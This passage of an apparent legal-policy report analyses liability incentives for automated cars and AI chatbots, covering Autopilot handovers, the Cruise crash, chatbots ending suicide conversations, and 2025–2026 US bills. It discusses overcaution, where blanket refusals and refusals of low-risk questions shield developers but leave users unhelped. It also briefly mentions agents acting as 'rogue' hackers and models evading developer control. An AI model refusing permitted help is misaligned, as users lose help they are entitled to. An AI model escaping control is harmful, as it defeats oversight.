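A maker could avoid a 10-second rule by giving 11 seconds' warning before handing over control. This would often be safer, because the driver would have time to look up and react. If it cut the chance of a crash to 5%, expected harm would fall to $250,000. But software can't always detect a danger that early, and drivers would learn to ignore warnings that came at every hint of trouble. Making the maker pay for all the harm would also give drivers less reason to respond. Courts could deal with this by reducing the maker's share when a driver ignored a clear and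 timely warning.

### What the US regulator found about Autopilot

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after several cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

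In crashes with video available, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although every car had detected hands on the wheel. Regaining full control in the last second would have been little use to these drivers.

The findings don't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame. NHTSA doesn't give a reason for the disengagements, and they may have innocent explanations. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes, and a driver who brakes or steers at the last moment also ends Autopilot. Switching off just before a crash would do little for Tesla's published safety statistics, which count a crash if Autopilot was active within the previous five seconds. Tesla also tells drivers that they are responsible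 while Autopilot is on, so it can blame them even if the system doesn't switch off.

A later report, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people in total. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had issued a recall over this problem in December 2023.

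The report also describes 55 crashes, which NHTSA studied in detail, where the driver seems to have turned the wheel far enough to cancel automatic steering without realising it, while cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. The other companies' systems that NHTSA tested paused steering help when the driver steered, then resumed it. A company that had to pay for crashes soon after a disengagement would have a reason to copy that design, even if it had never thought about shifting blame.

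### Reporting windows and handover rules

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report certain crashes if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a system that switches off a second before impact doesn't remove the duty to report. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency is keeping these requirements and plans to turn them into a permanent regulation.

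The order doesn't affect who pays damages. A jury could still put most of the blame on a driver who was handed control a second before the crash. But a legislature could use the 30-second window to create a presumption that the system was in control, since companies already have to collect the information.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose a state law that would define when responsibility passes from the computer to the human and when the human's own carelessness counts against them, so that a company couldn't use every human mistake to avoid liability. Their Jurist commentary, *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), notes that a UN standard for automated lane-keeping gives drivers 10 seconds to take over, but that no US state had adopted it. Even 10 seconds may not be enough if the car is already in a situation no driver could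 recover from.

Britain has put handover rules into an Act of Parliament. Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) covers cars that can demand that a person take over. The government must set requirements to secure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who may legally be in charge can notice the demand, including people with disabilities;
- they have long enough to prepare and take control;
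- the car keeps driving safely and legally until then;
- the car gives a second alert when the time runs out, and copes safely if nobody takes over.

A car that gave one second's notice, as in the example, would not meet these requirements.

Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, protects the person in the car from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This protection normally ends when the time for taking over runs out, but it continues if the car then fails to cope safely. It also covers offences that result from something the car did before the handover, provided the person drove carefully afterwards. A driver who received control a second before a crash would therefore have a good defence. These protections did not come into force immediately, and the government has said it aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

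These protections apply only to criminal offences. Damages are covered by a 2018 Act, which makes the car's insurer pay the victims when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Since the same insurer usually covers the human driver too, victims should get paid whether the car or the driver was in control. The manufacturer's incentive depends on how much the insurer can recover, and a dispute over a last-second handover could reduce that amount.

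### When the stopping manoeuvre does the harm

The British rules require a car to cope safely when nobody takes over, which usually means bringing itself to a stop. A crash in San Francisco shows why a standard stopping manoeuvre isn't always safe. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from reports Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

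The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its cars would pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and stay where they were after others. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 units and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA (2023) warned in its recall notice that moving after a crash can injure people or cause another crash.

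Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry standard defines this only as a stable, stopped condition, which isn't necessarily the least risky one. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see that something was badly wrong, but the car was already moving. Koopman thinks the car should have needed their approval before it moved again.

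A safe harbour for companies whose cars complete an approved stopping manoeuvre could have protected Cruise from liability for dragging the woman. Fines for blocking traffic could cause a similar problem by encouraging companies to make their cars pull over. Cruise had already clashed with the city over robotaxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and according to its recall report, the manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". The report doesn't suggest that Cruise put traffic ahead of safety, but a company that was often fined for blocking roads and rarely faced injury claims might be tempted to.

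### Chatbots that end a conversation

A chatbot's developer faces a similar choice when a user mentions suicide. The chatbot can continue the conversation, or show a helpline number and end it. Suppose that 10 users a year die if it continues and 15 if it stops. The transcripts might make the developer liable for 30% of the deaths if the chatbot continues, but only 5% if it stops, because its last message is then good advice. At $1 million per death, continuing costs the developer $3 million a year and stopping costs $750,000, even though stopping leads to five more deaths.

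If stopping prevented deaths instead, the incentive would be a good one. There is little evidence on this, and no published trial seems to have compared the two responses in people at risk of suicide.

Some studies suggest that withdrawing a chatbot or one of its features can hurt users. In February 2023 Replika, an AI companion app, removed its erotic role-play feature. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users' Reddit posts then became more negative, and many described something like grief. In a separate survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. But people who post on Reddit may be unusually attached to the app, and the survey had no comparison group. Neither study covered chatbots that end a single conversation.

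Continuing a conversation may also be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* wants the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm or suicide. Their amended complaint also criticises a 2024 OpenAI guideline against ending the conversation when users raised the subject. Anthropic took a different approach in 2025. It let some Claude models end abusive conversations, but instructed them not to if the user might be about to hurt themselves or someone else.

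The rules about rescuers could expose a developer to liability if its chatbot encourages dependence and then stops helping. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family. If a chatbot discourages a user from asking other people for help and then ends the conversation, the user may be worse off than if they had never used it. Under *Tindall*, an English court could find a duty of care if the developer should have known this would happen, and the chat logs might be evidence of that. American courts could reach a similar result if the user had relied on the chatbot for protection. But these rules come from cases about police, ambulances and people in physical danger, and courts may not extend them to software.

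Statutes in 2026 mostly require chatbot operators to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, and leave the rest of the response to the company. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January, requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include this referral for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York has a similar requirement. Neither law requires the chatbot to continue the conversation, so one that displayed a helpline number and stopped would probably comply.

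### Blanket refusals and excluded users

Developers can also avoid difficult conversations by having the model refuse to discuss the subject, and this is sometimes clearly right. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that OpenAI's testers found an early version of GPT-4 would readily answer a question about how to self-harm without being noticed. Refusing that request removes a danger the model would otherwise create.

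A developer could avoid liability by making its chatbot refuse every question about a sensitive subject. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and each year its mistakes injure two people while its warnings save ten others from similar injuries. At $1 million per injury, the answers prevent $8 million of harm overall but could cost the developer $2 million in damages. If the chatbot refuses all such questions, the ten people it would have warned get hurt, but they have no claim because the developer only failed to help them.

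Refusals can extend to harmless questions. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None directly answered the most dangerous questions, and Gemini also often declined low-risk ones, such as requests for statistics. The study didn't test whether these refusals harmed users, and the models have since changed.

Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for what AI models write. They want the law to encourage specific technical improvements, such as models quoting reliable sources or declining to answer only when they are likely to be wrong. In the medicines example, a developer that halved the injuries this way would save $1 million in damages, but refusing everything would save it $2 million. Liability alone would therefore favour blanket refusal, unless courts excused developers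 whose models answered with reasonable care.

Excluding a whole group of users is simpler still. If one in ten users accounts for 60% of a developer's expected claims, excluding that group cuts its expected liability by 60%, even if those users benefit most from the service. Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chats for under-18s may have protected some teenagers from harm. Others may have lied about their age, moved to a service with weaker safeguards or lost something they found helpful, and there is little evidence on how many did each. Excluding adults because of a mental illness may also be illegal. In Britain, for example, equality law generally forbids service providers from refusing to serve people because of a disability.

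### The case for letting systems stop

Stopping is often the safest thing a machine can do, so penalties for stopping could keep dangerous systems running. Suppose a car's sensors start to fail. If it drives on under human supervision, there is a 30% chance of a crash that does $5 million in damage, and the maker would pay 10% of the damages. If it stops in its lane, the chance of the same crash is only 5%, but the maker would pay all the damages. The maker therefore expects to pay $150,000 if the car drives on and $250,000 if it stops, even though stopping reduces the expected harm by $1.25 million. A rule that blamed the maker whenever its car stopped in traffic would add to the incentive to keep driving.

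The law could avoid rewarding either choice by charging the maker the same share of the harm whether the system stops or continues. Courts could instead ask whether a reasonable company would have designed the system to stop in that situation. They would then have to judge what would have happened if the system had made the other choice, which is easier in a case about a car with detailed sensor records than in one about a person in crisis.

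The UK Supreme Court has quoted an appeal judge who thought it would be strange to hold a careless rescuer liable for failing to save a drowning man who "would have drowned anyway" without the attempt. If developers had to pay whenever their chatbots failed to prevent a suicide, many would stop offering any help. Limiting liability to cases where the chatbot makes things worse avoids this, but it gives developers little reason to improve help that is poor but not harmful.

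Companies also need to be able to withdraw a whole product. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road on October 26, 2023, after its own review found that the fault could recur. A law that penalised it for abandoning passengers could have delayed that decision. OpenAI faced a harder choice with GPT-4o, the model at issue in *Raine*. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after many complained, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A duty to keep serving users who had become attached to the model would have prolonged its use by those most likely to depend on it. A duty to give them notice and direct them to other support would have been less dangerous, provided the company could still switch off a system immediately in an emergency.

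## American bills of 2025 and 2026, clause by clause

Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2025 and 2026 that would change what AI developers pay for harm, but none seems to have become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists only one AI bill as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images posted without consent. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

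The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But legal experts doubt that existing law makes developers liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay.

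This section compares the bills on three points: whether the amount a developer pays keeps rising with the harm, whether finding and disclosing a danger leaves the developer better or worse off, and whether the developer can pay less by withdrawing the system or passing responsibility to someone else.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced this bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. Durbin wants it to "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office.

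The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products. A claimant could sue the developer for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the system, or for selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability for a dangerous defect is strict, so it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

The bill has no cap, so the payment rises with the harm until the developer's money runs out. But it gives no method for valuing a death. Courts would probably rely on existing wrongful death law, under which a defendant can owe less for a death than for a disabling injury. Adding "including the value of the lost life to the person who died" to the bill's definition of harm, which already includes death, would correct this, provided courts valued that loss highly enough.

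Under Section 302, if the developer is not a party to the suit because it is insolvent, the deployer may be liable "to the same extent" as the developer would have been. This would give a hospital chain a reason to check that its AI suppliers are insured. However, the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, even for "personal" use, so a small business or a private customer could owe a bankrupt developer's damages. The clause also may not help when a developer can pay only part of the damages, because that developer could still be a party to the suit. Making only commercial deployers liable, for whatever damages the developer cannot pay, would fix both problems.

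The bill would give developers a reason to test their systems. Its definition of design includes "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning", so careless testing can count as careless design. The definition also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors", which makes it harder for a developer to argue that a dangerous ability was not part of the design. If defects usually cause the kind of accident that occurred, a court may infer a defect without proof of a specific one, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

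The duty to warn is weaker because it covers only what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the system "left the developer's control". Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in January and discovers in March that the model is unusually good at writing ransomware. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this in January, the developer doesn't have to warn anyone under this clause. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers arguably still controls it and would have to warn its users. The bill could remove this advantage of publishing weights by also covering dangers that the developer "discovers or should have discovered after release". Some states already require warnings after a sale, and the bill would let them keep stronger rules.

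A carmaker would gain little under this bill from software that hands over control just before a crash. The software would have had that flaw when the maker sold the car. The bill would make the driver liable only for substantially modifying the car or intentionally misusing it, not for ordinary inattention. If the maker therefore paid for all the harm, a last-second handover that made a crash more likely would cost it more than keeping control. But the bill has no clause on sharing damages with a careless driver, and a court might still apply the usual rules on shared fault.

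Companies harmed by AI agents may be unable to sue under the bill. Two of its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Elsewhere the bill uses "person" to include companies. Hugging Face might not be able to sue OpenAI under it. Replacing "individual" with "person" in section 301 would let companies sue, but Hugging Face would still have difficulty claiming for a defective product, because those claims depend on the system's condition at the time of "sale or distribution" and OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face.

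Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths although no court had yet held a developer liable. A more serious criticism is that section 501 applies the bill to harm that occurred before it became law. Making developers pay for past harm can compensate victims, but it cannot prevent that harm. It could also push a financially weak developer towards insolvency, where the threat of further damages would deter it less.

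### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill's start date, December 1, 2025, has passed. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), the bill aims to clear up liability uncertainty that slows the use of AI in medicine, law, finance and other professions.

A developer would be immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both available. The model card describes the product's training data, testing, limits and safeguards. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety. The developer must also tell professionals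 about known failures and suitable uses. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

Where the immunity applies, the developer pays no damages, whether an error misleads one doctor or ten thousand. Unlike the immunity in Illinois Senate Bill 3444, this one has no size threshold, so a developer could not gain by letting a failure grow, but it also would not save money on damages by keeping the failure small. The doctors might still be liable for malpractice, but they can't repair the model.

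The immunity would make it safer for a developer to disclose the dangers it knows about, since injured clients generally couldn't use the disclosures to win damages from it. The bill gives less reason to look for new dangers. A developer that "discovers a new and material failure mode" has 30 days to update its documents, or it loses its immunity for any later harm the missing update causes. A developer that never discovers the failure keeps its immunity unless its ignorance was reckless.

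Suppose a flaw in an accounting tool does clients $1 million of harm a month for a year. A $500,000 test would find the flaw at the start, and publishing the flaw would cost the developer $3 million in sales. The last column shows the effect of changing "discovers" to "discovers or reasonably should have discovered", assuming that a reasonable developer would have run the test and that the missing update causes all the harm after the first month.

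| What the developer does | Cost under the bill | Cost with the changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $0 | $11 million |
| Tests and publishes the flaw | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Tests and says nothing | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |

Under the original wording, the cheapest choice is not to test. The changed wording makes it cheapest to test and publish.

The strongest criticism of the bill is that it rewards developers for describing a flaw without requiring them to fix it. Once the accounting tool's documents mention the flaw, the developer could leave it in place and remain immune, unless a court considered this reckless. Ending the immunity for flaws the developer "could have repaired at reasonable cost" would again give developers a reason to repair them.

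A developer could also avoid liability by adding a professional to its service. The immunity doesn't apply to a legal chatbot that advises the public directly, but if a lawyer spends ten seconds approving each answer, the developer could argue that a professional was using the tool. Limiting the immunity to cases where the professional had "a reasonable opportunity to check the output" would make that argument harder.

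### The draft CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress use such drafts to invite comments before introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

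The draft addresses a gap in current law that Weil has criticised. He told Bloomberg that if an AI agent did something that would be criminal for a person, there might be nobody to hold liable. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

Press accounts of the draft don't mention a cap on the payment. If there is no cap, the payment would rise with the harm up to the value of the developer's assets, as under other forms of strict liability. The $5 billion developer in the earlier example would still choose the basic safety regime. Requiring developers to show that they could pay for a specified amount of harm would change this only if the amount were high enough and the insurer charged less for safer models.

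As in the testing example, strict liability would reward testing only if victims could trace the harm often enough. AI agents can do a lot of damage without leaving evidence that outsiders can find, so a developer might still prefer to keep few records. A legal presumption that the agent caused the harm "if the developer did not keep adequate logs" would make keeping few records less attractive.

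Whether a developer could shift liability to the user depends on how the final text treats human approval. An agent might ask its user to approve each step, including steps the user has no way of judging. If approval made the user liable, developers would have a reason to add approval prompts that don't improve safety. The law could avoid this by counting approval only when the user understood the risk.

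The strongest objection to the draft, as to strict liability in general, is that developers might withhold useful abilities. Ramakrishnan proposes excusing developers that had taken reasonable care, which would avoid this, but victims would then recover damages less often.

### The Senate proposal on rogue agents

Hawley announced another bill on September 29, 2026, with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley told a Senate hearing that if a recklessly made product causes significant harm, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

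Reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill by October 1. Roll Call described it as upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced it.

The reports also describe the standard for liability differently. Roll Call refers to reckless design, but Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, whereas reasonable care includes looking for risks. A company that pays only for hazards it knows about saves money by not testing, but it has a reason to test if it must also pay for hazards it should have found.

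One argument for a recklessness standard is that it would protect careful developers from being sued over every cyberattack. But the bill could keep that standard and still encourage testing by adding that "releasing a model without reasonable tests of its hacking ability is reckless".

Dividing liability between developers and users can also let developers shift blame to their customers. A developer might warn customers not to connect its agent to the internet, while selling it for tasks that need a connection. After an attack, the developer could argue that the customer had deployed the agent recklessly. The senators could prevent this by adding that a use the developer encouraged or should have expected does not reduce the developer's liability.

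At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that the need to prove intent could limit the use of criminal law, and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The AI Futures Project, METR and Apollo Research also sent witnesses. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and preserving records of agents' reasoning.

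The administration has told companies to report incidents. Eastland reports that on October 9 its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A developer that barely monitors its agents will find fewer incidents to report, so a reporting period that starts only when the developer discovers an incident could reward poor monitoring. A better rule would start the period when a reasonable developer would have discovered the incident.

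The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in summer 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office. Having a switch doesn't settle who pays when a company uses it too late, or when using it causes harm.

### A duty of care and the override of state law

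Most American tort law comes from the states, so a federal law could reduce what developers pay by overriding state law. Suppose Congress barred every state tort claim against the $5 billion developer and gave victims no federal claim instead. Unless fines or other pressures deterred it, the developer would save money by dropping its $10 million basic safety regime. That would raise the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1% to 2%, adding $2 billion of expected harm.

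In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would combine a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators had published no text by September 14.

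The effect on liability depends on who can enforce the duty. If victims can sue over a breach, the damages will add to the pressure on developers. If only the government can enforce it and the override covers state tort claims, developers could owe victims nothing after a catastrophe. Developers would also have less reason to look for danger if the duty covered only risks they already knew about. The bill could avoid both problems by extending the duty to risks a reasonable developer would discover and adding that "nothing in this Act limits a claim for damages under state law".

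The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on June 4, 2026, would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Suits like *Raine* should survive because ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, but the bill might block state laws written specifically for AI developers, such as Rhode Island's proposed liability bill. An exception for "any state law on liability for damages" would protect both.

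The same draft would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models, obtain a form of third-party audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). These duties could make it harder for a developer to avoid learning about dangers its models pose. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, opposed the draft on the day it was released, saying in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Many observers think the draft is unlikely to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

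Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states offer greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) points out that this may leave substantial room for state law, even though the draft's stated goal is a single federal rulebook. That would help deterrence, because victims could still use state law where the federal rules fell short.

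The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would explicitly allow stronger state protections. The RISE Act would block state claims covered by its immunity, though not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Under the RISE Act, a patient injured by a doctor's AI tool could therefore lose an existing negligence claim against the developer without gaining a federal one.

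### A threshold for blocking a model

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block only models that could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

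These figures resemble the thresholds in Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would have cancelled damages after a large disaster. The Anthropic draft, as TechSpot describes it, instead concerns when officials may stop a release, and TechSpot mentions no provision on liability. If the draft does not change tort law, a developer whose model injured 49 people would owe them the same damages as before.

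Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused the draft of letting technology companies set acceptable body counts. The threshold leaves smaller dangers to other laws, which would be a serious gap if those laws were weak. But some threshold is hard to avoid when the government's only option is to block a whole model. A sentence stating that the threshold "does not affect liability for harm" would prevent companies from using the threshold as a defence.

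The threshold could still affect how companies investigate danger. Independent evaluators would examine the models periodically and report any risk above the threshold to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. The evaluations would be mandatory, so a developer couldn't avoid a report by not testing. But the developer could pay the evaluators, provided this didn't affect their independence, and it would have a strong interest in an estimate of 45 casualties instead of 55. Having the government assign the evaluators would reduce the pressure on them to produce the lower estimate.

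The table compares the main liability proposals.

| Proposal | Latest known status | Does the payment keep rising? | Does looking for danger pay? | Can the blame move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Referred to committee in 2025 | Yes, until the money runs out, but a death may cost less than an injury | Usually; the duty to warn is weak after weights are published | Mainly through modification or intentional misuse |
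| RISE Act | Referred to committee in 2025 | No, it stays at zero within the immunity | No, discovery creates a duty to publish | Yes, to the professional |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Probably, until the money runs out | If victims can trace the harm | Depends on how it treats human approval |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Announced September 2026; reports differ on introduction | No limit reported | Not if liability requires known risks | Possibly, to a reckless user |
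| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | No text by September 14, 2026 | Only if victims can sue | Depends on whether the duty covers undiscovered risks | Unknown |
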